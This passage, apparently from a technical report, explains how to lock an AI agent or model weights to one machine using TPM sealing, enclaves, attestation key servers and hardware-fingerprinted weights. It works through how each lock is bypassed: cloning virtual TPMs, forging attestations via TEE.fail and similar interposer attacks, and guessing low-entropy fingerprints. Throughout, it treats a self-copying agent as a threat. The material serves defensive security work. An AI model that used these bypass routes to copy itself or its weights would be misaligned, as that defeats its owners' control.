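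Campus Technology's *Vista SP1 To Enhance Security, Block Piracy* (2007) reports that Microsoft announced countermeasures in December. Vista's first service pack would disable two exploits, this one and another that reset the activation deadline, in some cases to the year 2099. According to Microsoft's *Taking the next step with Windows Vista SP1*, an additional update would look for traces of both and alert the customer. The imitation satisfied the original check but left signs that a later check could look for. This is the usual pattern, and a vendor that can update its software every month may do reasonably well against such exploits. But an agent's owner cannot add a later check to a copy that stays offline and never installs the update.

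The countermeasures did not end the imitation, which also worked against Windows 7. From Windows 8 on, PC makers put a different key in each computer's firmware. Anyone who controls the machine can still read this key, but a recording now contains one computer's key instead of a whole product line's, and a server can detect when many computers use it. An agent's lock should likewise require a different answer for each installation, so that one leaked answer does not unlock them all.

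In the same service pack, Microsoft dropped the mode that locked out users whose copies appeared unlicensed. Vista would then detect more imitations but restrict them less, which suits a product with millions of honest users because a false refusal would anger them. A refusal that the copier can ignore does little to protect an agent with access to a bank account.

### Removing the check

Somebody who removes the check doesn't need to know anything about Alder. To make removal harder, software makers repeat the check in many places, tangle the code around it and have the program test itself for changes. These measures slow the copier down, and a casual copier will give up. They do little to protect an agent with a short, readable harness, because the copier can replace the harness.

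It is better to design the agent so that an attacker gains nothing by removing the check. If the agent's credentials are encrypted with an environmental key, they stay unreadable after the check is removed. If its model runs on a provider's server, the copy still needs the provider to answer its requests.

### Copying from memory

An administrator of the host can read the credentials in memory while the agent is using them. A chip that holds the decryption key doesn't prevent this if the decrypted credentials end up in the same memory.

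The data's exposure depends mainly on how long it stays unlocked. An agent that makes 20 payments a day and unlocks its bank credentials for two seconds each time exposes them for 40 seconds a day. About one in 2,000 memory images saved at random moments would contain them. Keeping the unlocked periods short reduces the danger from accidental snapshots much more than from intruders, because an intruder who stays on the host can wait for the next payment. It is better for the chip to sign each payment itself, so that the credentials never enter memory.

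Nothing similar is possible for weights on ordinary hardware. A 70-gigabyte model uses all its weights to answer each request, and reloading them every time would make the agent too slow. Encrypting the weights on disk protects them if someone steals the disk or a backup, but not while the model is running.

### Could an unreadable program protect the check?

Someone who couldn't understand the agent's code couldn't find the check or extract a key hidden beside it. Obfuscation is the attempt to make a program unintelligible without changing what it does. Ideally, the obfuscated program would be what cryptographers call a virtual black box, meaning that someone who had it could learn no more than by sending inputs to a sealed box and reading the outputs.

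Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof starts with two small programs. Program C contains two long random numbers, α and β. It returns β if its input is α, and zero otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β, and zero otherwise.

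Someone who can only send inputs to the two sealed boxes will practically never guess α, so both boxes return zero and C looks the same as a program that returns zero for everything. But someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can give C to D as input. D returns 1, which proves that C is the real one, a fact the sealed boxes hide. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program, and later construct programs whose complete source code anyone can recover from any working version.

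It may still be possible to hide the check in some programs. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived and leave open that useful kinds of programs can be obfuscated. But they also construct encryption and signature schemes that are secure in normal use, yet anyone who has a program containing the key can extract it. No vendor can therefore guarantee to hide a key in every program.

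Even perfect obfuscation would be of limited help against copying. An obfuscated check that accepts Alder's readings would also accept them on Birch. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about programs meant to run only once. Ordinary software can't enforce that limit, because the user can copy the program before running it. Obfuscation could help prevent removal of the check, but clones and replayed answers would still work.

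### What later work on obfuscation changes

Later research mostly pursued a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated program came from. As Gupte and colleagues explain, this is equivalent to guaranteeing that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of comparable length that does the same thing.

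This applies to machine locks because the invoice agent can be written in two versions that behave identically. One compares its fingerprint and exits on a mismatch, while the other keeps everything encrypted under a key made from the readings. If the readings are impossible to guess, the encrypted version reveals nothing useful on Birch. The plain version must then hide just as much if the maker pads it to the same length and obfuscates it. Alder's serial numbers are guessable, so the encrypted version doesn't hide much for long, and obfuscating the plain version isn't guaranteed to do better.

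For years, every proposed method relied on new assumptions, and researchers broke several of them. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* gave a construction based on four assumptions that cryptographers had long studied for other purposes. A quantum computer would break one of the four. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) notes that nobody has yet found a quantum-resistant construction based on equally well-founded assumptions.

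It is also much too slow, and nobody is close to running a language model this way. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, call the technique "far from practical", a judgment they kept when they revised the paper in June 2026. They estimate that their method speeds up one step by a factor of at least 2^118, or about 3 × 10^35, which suggests how far earlier methods were from being usable. Another part of the calculation is now the bottleneck.

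A more limited tool closely resembles a machine lock. *Lockable Obfuscation* (Goyal, Koppula and Waters, 2017) describes a program that computes a value from its input and releases a hidden message only if the value equals a chosen "lock". For Alder, the input would be the readings, the lock the fingerprint, and the message the key to the credentials. The construction needs only one well-studied assumption. Unlike a simple environmental key, it also hides the calculation, so a thief couldn't see which readings matter. But *Lockable Obfuscation from Circularly Insecure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Kluczniak) states that the guarantee requires the lock value to have high entropy, so it fails for guessable serial numbers. The program also releases the key to anyone who supplies the right readings.

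Programs encoded in quantum states are an exception to the rule that anyone can copy a program, because nobody can in general duplicate an unknown quantum state. Gupte and colleagues cite work by Broadbent, Karvonen and Lord in which, for certain problems, two separate recipients cannot both use one quantum program. An agent that runs on ordinary computers can't use this protection.

### What a shielded processor makes possible

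Theoretical results are more encouraging if the program can rely on a small piece of trusted hardware. *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (Goldreich and Ostrovsky, 1995) assumes a processor that holds a secret key and that nobody can look inside. The program and its data are stored encrypted in ordinary memory. The processor decrypts each piece internally, works on it, and encrypts the result before writing it back. A copy of the memory is useless on another machine because that machine's processor lacks the key.

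The owner of the host can still see which memory locations the processor uses and in what order. If the invoice agent reads the same location every Monday, the owner can infer that it deals with the same supplier each time, even though the record is encrypted. The processor could hide this pattern by reading the entire memory for each request, but with a million locations, that would take a million times the work.

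Goldreich and Ostrovsky found a much faster method. The processor keeps moving and re-encrypting the data, so the sequence of memory locations it accesses looks the same for any two inputs that take equally long. The slowdown grows only as a power of the logarithm of the running time. For a million steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a power of three would give a slowdown factor of 8,000, ignoring constants. They also proved that any such method must slow the program by a factor at least proportional to the logarithm.

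Complete protection of a program is possible in principle, but it depends on hardware and adds overhead. A language model may need less of this protection than other programs. If it uses all its weights for every word, it reads them in nearly the same order each time, so the order reveals little. In models that use different groups of weights for different words, the choice of group could reveal something about the text. The protection also assumes that nobody can look inside the processor, which is much harder to ensure in practice than in theory, especially when the copier owns the machine. If the processor or security chip is itself virtual, a clone may include it.

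### An acceptance test

A reviewer can test a lock by copying the agent in a laboratory. The copies should run on an isolated network with dummy credentials and a test bank account. Before running each copy, the reviewer writes down the expected result. The reviewer then judges the copy by what it does, such as whether its payment request reaches the test bank, because a message on the screen proves little. The maker should provide a version without the machine comparison so the reviewer doesn't have to alter the program.

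| What the reviewer tries | Expected with a lock in software only | Expected with a hardware key or a server as well |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's folder on a different computer | Refuses | Refuses |
| Full disk image on another computer of the same model | Refuses | Refuses |
| Clone of a virtual machine with new identifiers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Clone with the original identifiers | Runs | Refuses, or loses permission when the server sees two clients |
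| Clone of a running virtual machine, with its memory | Runs | May use what was already unlocked; fails at the next use of the hardware key or server |
| Version without the comparison, on an unauthorized computer | Runs; with an environmental key, can't read the credentials | Can't read the credentials or get permission |
| Old snapshot from before the owner released the license | Runs | Refuses if the server recorded the release |
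| Rightful computer with a new disk or updated drivers | Runs | Runs |
| Rightful virtual machine moved to another physical host | Runs | Runs, perhaps after approved re-enrollment |

For some tests, the expected result is "Runs" even though the host is unauthorized. If a software-only lock refuses a clone that has the original identifiers, it has detected some other difference between the two hosts, and the reviewer should find out what that difference is. It may be the processor model, in which case the clone would run on a computer with the same model.

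Every refusal should happen before the agent reads its task list, loads a credential or contacts a model. If the design includes an alarm, the message should arrive, and a copy without a network connection should still refuse. The reviewer should also save the authorized test machine's memory at several moments and check whether the dummy credentials appear in it. If they appear when no payment is in progress, the agent is keeping them unlocked for too long.

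Restoring a snapshot can also lock out the rightful user. When a Global Graphics customer returns a virtual machine to a snapshot from before activation, the machine loses its activation, but the company's server still counts it. The customer can't reuse the product key unless spare activations remain. The owner of an agent should know before an emergency whether restoring a backup will use up the last activation.

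A pass is good evidence that the lock stops accidental copying, especially if the reviewer repeats each test. If 30 out of 30 copies refuse to run, the true share that would run could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 refusals out of 300, that limit falls to about 1 percent. These figures apply only to copies like the ones tested. A determined copier can study the lock and look for a case the reviewer left out, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the lock would resist such a person.

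Passing the clone tests also doesn't show that nobody has already recorded the rightful machine's answers or copied its memory, and the tests don't cover an agent that starts a different, unlocked model on another computer. The results also go out of date, because an update to the virtualization software can change which identifiers a clone keeps. The firm should therefore repeat the tests after each such update and whenever it changes providers.

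## Keeping the key in hardware

If Alder contains a chip with a secret key that no software can read, a copy on Birch lacks the key it needs, even if Birch reports all of Alder's serial numbers. On most office computers, this chip is a TPM (Trusted Platform Module). Some TPMs are separate chips on the main board, and others are built into the processor.

The accounting firm could use Alder's TPM in two ways. For payments, the TPM can create a signing key and keep the private half inside, while the firm registers the public half with the bank. The bank then accepts only payments that Alder's TPM has signed. Signing doesn't protect data the agent has to read, such as its stored memory or the weights of a model, so the firm can use sealing for these. The TPM guards a decryption key and releases it only after the computer has started with approved software.

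### Measuring the start-up

A computer starts in stages. The firmware on the main board loads a small program called the boot loader, which loads the operating system. In a measured start-up, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. The TPM keeps the results in registers that no program can set directly. A program can only add a measurement (H is again a hash function):

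new value = H(old value, measurement)

The registers used for this return to their starting value only when the computer restarts.

A toy version that replaces hashing with simple arithmetic shows why the order and content of every stage matter. Each step multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. Alder's register starts at 0, and the three measurements are 17 for the firmware, 42 for the boot loader and 8 for the operating system. The register goes from 0 to 17, then to 93, then to 87.

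Suppose somebody installs an altered boot loader with the measurement 43. The register reaches 94 and then 90 instead of 87, which reveals the change. The altered loader can't withdraw its own measurement, because the firmware sent it before the loader ran. In the toy version, the loader could still bring the register back to 87 by reporting a false measurement of 5 for the operating system. With a real hash function, nobody has a practical way to find such a value.

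Nothing measures the first piece of code before it runs, so the computer's maker has to protect it from changes. Every later measurement depends on that protection.

### Sealing a key

At enrollment, the administrator starts Alder with approved software and has the TPM seal K, the random key that decrypts the agent's credentials and memory. The TPM encrypts K together with the condition "register = 87", using a storage key that never leaves the chip. The sealed key goes on the disk beside the encrypted files.

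Each later time the agent starts, its program sends the sealed key back to the TPM. The TPM returns K if the register holds 87, and an error otherwise. The chip does the comparison itself, so a copier can't bypass this check by editing the agent's program.

If somebody copies Alder's whole disk to Birch, which is the same model, Birch will have the same firmware, boot loader and operating system, so its register will also reach 87. But Birch still can't recover K, because Alder's TPM encrypted the sealed key with its own storage key, and Birch's TPM has a different one. A thief can't guess K from purchase records, because it is random. Alder can still recover K after its disk is replaced and restored from a backup, so this method needs no rule about how many readings may change.

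Next, the firm installs a firmware update on Alder, which changes the first measurement from 17 to 18. The register goes to 18, 96 and 96, and the TPM keeps K sealed. This kind of false refusal is the main practical nuisance of sealing. Windows users sometimes see this when their computer asks for a disk recovery key after an update.

The administrator can prevent it by working out the new value in advance, perhaps on a test computer of the same model, and sealing a second copy of K to 96. Current TPMs can also be set to release K for any register value that the owner has approved with a signature. The administrator would then sign 96 on a computer the agent can't reach. Since a real TPM has separate registers for different stages, the administrator could also leave the firmware out of the condition, but then altered firmware would get K as well.

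After the update, the copy sealed to 87 still exists. If the update closed a security hole, somebody could reinstall the old firmware on Alder, bring the register back to 87 and obtain K. After such an update, the firm should encrypt the files again with a new key. It still needs a recovery code in a safe, because the TPM is lost if the main board burns out.

### An intruder on the right machine

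The registers record what the computer loaded, so a later break-in doesn't change them. Someone who takes over Alder at noon finds the register still at 87, as the agent did that morning, and can ask the TPM for K.

The agent's program can make this harder by adding one more measurement to the register once it has K. A measurement of 50, for example, changes the register from 87 to 11, and the TPM won't release K again until Alder restarts. The intruder then has to find K in the computer's memory, which an administrator can do if K is still there.

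The signing key is better protected than K because the intruder can't copy its private half out of Alder's TPM. The intruder can still have the TPM sign payments, even from Birch by forwarding requests to Alder, but only until the firm cleans or unplugs Alder. An intruder who has copied K can still decrypt every old backup made under it after that.

### Virtual TPMs

A rented virtual machine normally has no access to the TPM of the physical computer beneath it, so the provider's software emulates one. This virtual TPM has registers and seals keys like a real one, but its storage key is ordinary data held by the layer that runs the virtual machine. Whoever controls that layer can copy the virtual TPM together with the disk, and the clone will unseal every key.

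The same property is useful when a provider moves a running virtual machine to another physical host. The virtual TPM moves with it, so the agent can still unseal its keys and is not wrongly refused. But the lock then binds the agent to the virtual machine, whichever host it runs on.

Some virtualization products let the administrator choose whether a clone gets a copy of the original's virtual TPM or a new one, so a firm that relies on a virtual TPM should run its clone tests with both settings. A virtual TPM is nearly as good as a physical chip against an intruder or an agent confined to the virtual machine, but the person who runs the virtualization software can copy it like any other file.

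### Enclaves

After either kind of TPM releases K, both K and everything it decrypts are in ordinary memory. An enclave removes much of this exposure because the processor encrypts the enclave's memory. The industry calls the use of enclaves confidential computing.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three properties of an enclave. Even the core of the operating system can't read the enclave's memory. Debugging features, which could expose or alter the running program, are turned off. The enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. Intel's SGX protects part of a program in this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

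An administrator of the host can still switch the enclave off, send it requests and observe it from outside. TDXRay, a research tool, traces from the host which memory locations an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's constant reshuffling of memory was meant to prevent this kind of leak. In its reply, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP is designed to resist, and advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

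An enclave also does not restrain the program inside it. If the firm puts the whole agent in an enclave, with its harness, tools and weights, the enclave does not protect the weights from a misbehaving agent.

### Graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors, so an enclave in the main processor protects only part of the computation. According to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor to support confidential computing. It protects the entire chip and the attached memory. The main processor still launches every calculation and handles the text and the weights in readable form, so it has to run an enclave too. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a trust boundary that extends beyond the main processor.

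The host's owner could tap the connection that carries data between the two chips. In one arrangement that NVIDIA supports, each confidential virtual machine gets one graphics processor, and the data passing between them is encrypted. The release notes cover the H100, the H200 and the newer B200.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a simpler design in which only the graphics processor can decrypt the weights. The main processor needs no enclave because it only passes along encrypted data it can't read. Some accelerators (chips for AI calculations) have no such protection. The operator can reserve one of these for a single enclave on the main processor, but the weights then travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach isn't completely secure.

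### Releasing the weights' key

Suppose the accounting firm stops calling a remote model and licenses one whose developer keeps the weights secret. The encrypted weights go to a server in the firm's office, called Cedar, and the developer runs a key server elsewhere. The exchange between them follows the design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a check of Cedar's identity added:

1. Cedar starts the approved program in an enclave. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and opens an encrypted connection to the key server.
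2. Cedar's processor signs a document containing the program's hash, the fresh public key and an identifier of the processor. The program sends this document to the key server.
3. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the processor's maker, that the hash is on its list of approved programs, and that the identifier is Cedar's.
4. If everything is in order, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the fresh public key and sends it to Cedar. Only the program in the enclave has the private key that opens it.

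The fresh keys prevent replay, because someone who records Cedar's document and resends it from Birch gets a reply that only Cedar's enclave can open. Changing the program doesn't help either, since an altered program has a different hash. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar arrangement for confidential virtual machines, so the host can run the service but can't read the model.

This moves much of the risk to the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud provider. If the provider's key service holds the key, the intruder can change one access rule and decrypt the weights without touching an enclave. A developer who builds a separate key server avoids this attack but has to secure the server and make sure it checks attestations correctly.

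The key server can also run inside the enclave system, so that the key never leaves protected memory. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, defines five levels of security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the top two levels, meant for models whose theft would be dangerous, effectively require this third arrangement. They add that it is hard to build on current enclaves that lack their own permanent storage.

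Old versions of the enclave program need the same care as old firmware. If the developer fixes a flaw in a new version but leaves the old version's hash on the list of approved programs, an attacker can run the flawed version and receive the key. An approved program can also leak the weights by design. To rule this out, the developer and the host's owner can each read the source code, build the program themselves and check that they get identical files.

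### A genuine machine or this machine

If the developer leaves the identifier out of the third step, the key server will accept any genuine processor of the right kind, including one the copier has just bought. The weights stay secret, because the new machine also has to run the approved program in an enclave. But an extra copy is now running in an unknown place, and the lock is meant to prevent such unnoticed copying.

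Much of the commercial literature covers only whether a system is genuine. NVIDIA describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", which is true of every properly maintained server of a given model. To bind an agent or an AI model to one machine, the owner has to record the processor's identity at enrollment and set the key server to require that identity before releasing the key.

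Intel's attestation service collects separate evidence from the main processor and the graphics processor, checks the first itself and forwards the second to NVIDIA's service. Two valid results don't by themselves prove that both chips are in the same computer. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed this in *TEE.fail* when they attacked software for confidential virtual machines. They forged the evidence for the main processor, then presented a graphics processor's attestation from a different computer, and the software accepted it as theirs.

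Naming the machine works well for a server like Cedar that stays in one office, but less well for rented machines, because the key server would not release the key whenever the provider moved the virtual machine to another physical host.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 broke the enclaves of both major makers of server processors. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are generations of memory, and current servers use DDR5.

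| Attack | Equipment | Access | Memory | Enclaves affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | Limited access to the main board | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory, for reading and writing; Intel attestation keys |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Direct access to the hardware | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Direct access, and control of the operating system | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys of fully updated Intel machines; signing keys inside AMD virtual machines |

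Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, who developed Battering RAM, say that data center maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the cost of WireTap. Chuang and colleagues, who developed TEE.fail, wanted to find out whether hobbyists could afford such an attack. They built their device from secondhand parts for less than a hundredth of the usual estimate of about $170,000, which came from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019).

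The stolen attestation keys are more dangerous than the stolen data, because whoever has such a key can sign a false statement on any computer, even one with no enclave, and it will appear to come from a genuine, updated machine. In one test, Chuang and colleagues ran AI work without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's scheme relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, so it fails when that machine's attestation does. A key server that accepted any genuine processor would give such a forger the key to the weights.

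A key server that accepts only Cedar's processor would refuse the forger, unless the forger had attacked that processor. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing such a list or a check of the machine's location. This works for a guarded data center, but Cedar is in the office of the licensee, who may be the person the developer is worried about. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* had already named end users who want access to licenses as likely attackers.

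Secret, another of the attacked systems, was a blockchain network in which all the validating computers shared one master key, so breaking a single enclave was enough to obtain it. An agent's owner can limit such damage by giving every machine its own credentials. The owner can't do the same with model weights, because every server that runs the model needs the same ones.

Intel and AMD both replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix. The company had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a team that included KU Leuven researchers. NVIDIA had known about TEE.fail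 since June 2025 and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

These replies partly reflect the limits of what an update can fix. When researchers reported a different physical attack that new firmware could counter, AMD also called it out of scope but issued fixes in December 2025, as AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records. TEE.fail exploits the way the processor encrypts memory, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change this on current processors. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, used a stronger method but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, far too little for a 70-gigabyte model. Intel gave up that method on its servers to raise the limit to a terabyte.

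The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. An agent trying to copy itself can't attach a circuit board to its own server, so it would need a human helper. The three attacks are therefore less of a threat than they sound in the headlines if the owner is mainly worried about the agent or a remote intruder. However, a person with a soldering iron has to extract an attestation key only once, and after that anyone who has the key can use it over a network.

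### Trusting the maker

Every check in the exchange between Cedar and the key server ultimately depends on a signature from the chip's maker. If the maker's signing keys leak, or the maker signs a false certificate under pressure from a government, the key server can't detect the problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list the possibility that somebody could plant a flaw at the manufacturer or tamper with hardware on its way to the data center.

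Honest mistakes are more common. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that Intel researchers had found a flaw in the reference code for TPMs that a local attacker could exploit. AMD's TPM code had the same flaw. AMD had released fixes months before it published its bulletin, but users still had to install them. In another case, a researcher announced that he had extracted, from an older Intel platform, a key that protects other SGX keys. Intel (2026) responded in April that he had physical access to machines without the latest fixes or the recommended write protection.

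Both cases suggest that a key server should refuse machines with outdated firmware, which it can detect through attestation. But the server can then also refuse the rightful host if someone neglects to update it.

Chip makers often run the checking services as well. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the company, which develops language models, relies on Intel's service to check its confidential virtual machines. Customers can get evidence that the service itself ran unmodified code, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, but that evidence also comes through Intel. A developer that wants to rely less on the chip maker can check the signatures itself, though it will still depend on the chips.

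### What AI laboratories say they do

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted runs models in confidential virtual machines with protected graphics processors. Cohere's *Security Model* says the goal is to prevent anyone but the customer, including Cohere, from reading the customer's prompts and responses. It makes no comparable promise about weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum essay, argues that protecting customers' data and protecting weights go together. If the weights are readable only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same protections that guard the customers' data.

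Anthropic has been more explicit about weights. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system the company was working on. Anthropic said it was "still early in this work" and declined to predict which features would follow. The paper is a research plan and doesn't establish that Claude's weights have this protection today.

In that plan, a small program called the loader runs on its own isolated virtual machine. It receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them and sends them to the accelerator. The rest of the system can request calculations from the loader but never receives the weights. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure server has signed. A TPM measures the loader's start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is correct.

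Anthropic acknowledges a gap in the plan, since not all accelerators support confidential computing and the features for sharing encrypted memory with them weren't yet well established. Until they are, Anthropic relies on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the virtualization software. An insider at a provider might be able to bypass the loader, which an outside intruder would have to get past. Anthropic asks chip designers who haven't yet built the protection into their accelerators to do so.

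For an agent that might copy itself, the division between the loader and the rest is the most useful part of the plan. The agent's harness and tools can run outside the loader, where they may change every week. Even an agent that takes over everything outside the loader can't read the weights and can only request output. Anthropic is also considering a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold decrypted weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, which is plenty for text, a 70-gigabyte model would take about eight days to copy out.

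## Tying model weights to a kind of chip

Enclaves can keep weights secret, but they need special processors and a key server. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) explores a cheaper approach. It alters the weights so that a model works properly only on chips with certain quirks or features, which ordinary graphics processors already have.

Model weights can be tied to a kind of chip with a hard lock or a soft lock. A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key computed from the chip, so the model does no better than guessing on the wrong chip. A soft lock leaves the weights usable but trains the model to be inaccurate or slow on hardware that lacks a particular feature.

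Both locks are meant to stop a thief who has the locked weights and knows the model's design but has no authorized chip. But Clifford and colleagues write that even against such a thief, "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security", because a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. They recommend using the locks in addition to encryption and secure hardware. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these locks or an attack on them, though later work is relevant to both.

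### A key from the clock

A hard lock is an environmental key applied to weights. Suppose the developer whose model runs on Cedar, the accounting firm's server, doesn't want to operate a key server. Cedar has an RTX A6000, a graphics processor for workstations. A small program makes the chip add numbers repeatedly and counts the clock cycles this takes. It repeats the test 2,048 times and keeps the lowest count, which on Cedar is 309,338, or 4b85a in hexadecimal.

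The developer encrypts the weights with a key made from this count and sends Cedar only the encrypted file. Measuring the chip and decrypting the weights slow down loading but not the model's answers.

Clifford and colleagues tested the scrambling on ResNet18, a small model that sorts pictures into ten categories. The model was correct 95.4 percent of the time with the right fingerprint, the same as before scrambling, and 10 percent of the time, or chance level, with any other. This confirms that the scrambled weights are useless without the right fingerprint, as one would expect of any sound encryption. The test did not measure how hard it is to find that fingerprint.

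### Making each guess expensive

A thief can try one clock count after another. The owner can't add entropy to the chip's fingerprint, so Clifford and colleagues tried to make each guess take longer.

With ordinary encryption, a thief can tell with little computation that a guessed key is wrong. The weights of a trained model cluster around zero, while weights decrypted with the wrong key are spread evenly over all possible values. A few thousand weights should be enough to see the difference, so the thief probably doesn't have to decrypt the whole file.

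One remedy is to shuffle the weights into an order generated from the fingerprint. If a thief guesses the fingerprint wrong, unshuffling gives the same numbers in the wrong order. Their statistics still look right, so the thief has to run the model on test pictures to check the guess.

Another remedy changes the weights before encrypting them. If they follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program replaces each weight X with

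Y = ½ [1 + erf((X − μ) / (σ√2))]

where erf is a standard function for calculating areas under the bell curve. Y is simply the share of weights smaller than X. A weight at the mean becomes 0.5, and one a standard deviation above it becomes 0.84. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so is the result of decrypting them with a wrong key. When the program converts either one back into weights, it gets a plausible bell curve.

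This method fails on real models because they have a few extreme weights. The share for such a weight is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, which converts back to infinity and ruins the model. Clifford and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a lookup table built from the model's actual weights. This takes few resources for 16-bit weights, which have only 65,536 possible values.

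### From a million guesses to a dozen

The clock count has five hexadecimal digits, so it has at most 1,048,576 possible values, or 20 bits of entropy. The table shows the processor time needed to try them all on the small test model.

| Scrambling method | Processor time per guess | All 2^20 values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | 0.3 seconds | 3.6 days |
| Encryption after evening out the weights | 1.3 seconds | 16 days |
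| Shuffling | 2.7 seconds | 33 days |

A hundred processor cores would finish even the longest search in about eight hours. Each guess takes longer with a larger model, because unscrambling time grows in proportion to the number of weights. A model with 35 billion weights has about 3,500 times as many as the test model, so a guess that took 2.7 seconds would take about 2.6 hours, and the full search would take about 310 years of processor time.

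The published measurements contain only twelve fixed values, so the margin is much smaller than it would be if every count were equally likely. The RTX 3090 and the A6000 both give 4b85a, and the RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 8000 share another value. Two older chips give counts that vary from run to run, one within a range of 32 values and the other within 768. A thief who tried all the published values would need at most 812 guesses, or 37 minutes at 2.7 seconds each. The twelve fixed values would take about half a minute. Even for the 35-billion-weight model, twelve guesses would take about 31 hours on one core.

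Clifford and colleagues describe 20 bits as a strict upper limit and expect the real entropy to be "considerable", but say that measuring it would require a large experiment on varied hardware. Their own tables are less encouraging, since twelve equally likely values amount to less than four bits.

A thief with an A6000 doesn't have to guess, because the chip produces the right count. A thief without a suitable chip can rent one for an hour, run the measuring program and decrypt the weights, which then work on any machine with enough memory. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers who have physical access to the authorized hardware. But when that hardware is on general sale, it is hard to keep anyone from getting access to the same kind of chip.

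A software update can also make the lock fail on the correct machine. With PyTorch 2.1, a common library for running AI models, an A6000 gave 4b85a under CUDA 12.1 (NVIDIA's programming software) and 4465a under CUDA 11.8. The count depends on the software as well as the chip, so the developer would have to issue Cedar a new file after some updates or store the key for several versions.

### A key from rounding errors

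Computers round most calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Graphics processors differ in how they split long sums into parts and in how many digits they keep in intermediate results. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), earlier experiments found that three successive NVIDIA data center chips used 24, 25 and 26 bits for the running total.

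Clifford and colleagues turn this into a fingerprint by sending the same random input through a small network in batches of different sizes. The answers should be identical, but rounding makes them differ slightly, and the program hashes the list of differences.

The hash is 256 bits long but has far less entropy than that. The 38 published combinations of chip and software produced only 27 different hashes. Graphics processors of the same model gave the same hash when they ran the same software, so the fingerprint is not specific to an individual device, as Clifford and colleagues at one point describe it. Even different models, an A6000, an A40 and an RTX 3090 Ti, shared one hash. Updating an A6000 from PyTorch 2.0 to 2.1 changed its hash, although the CUDA version stayed the same.

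Rounding behavior is also not secret. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) used it for the opposite purpose, to identify which chip a provider was really using. With access to the model's internals, its method told graphics processors apart by the model's behavior with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy.

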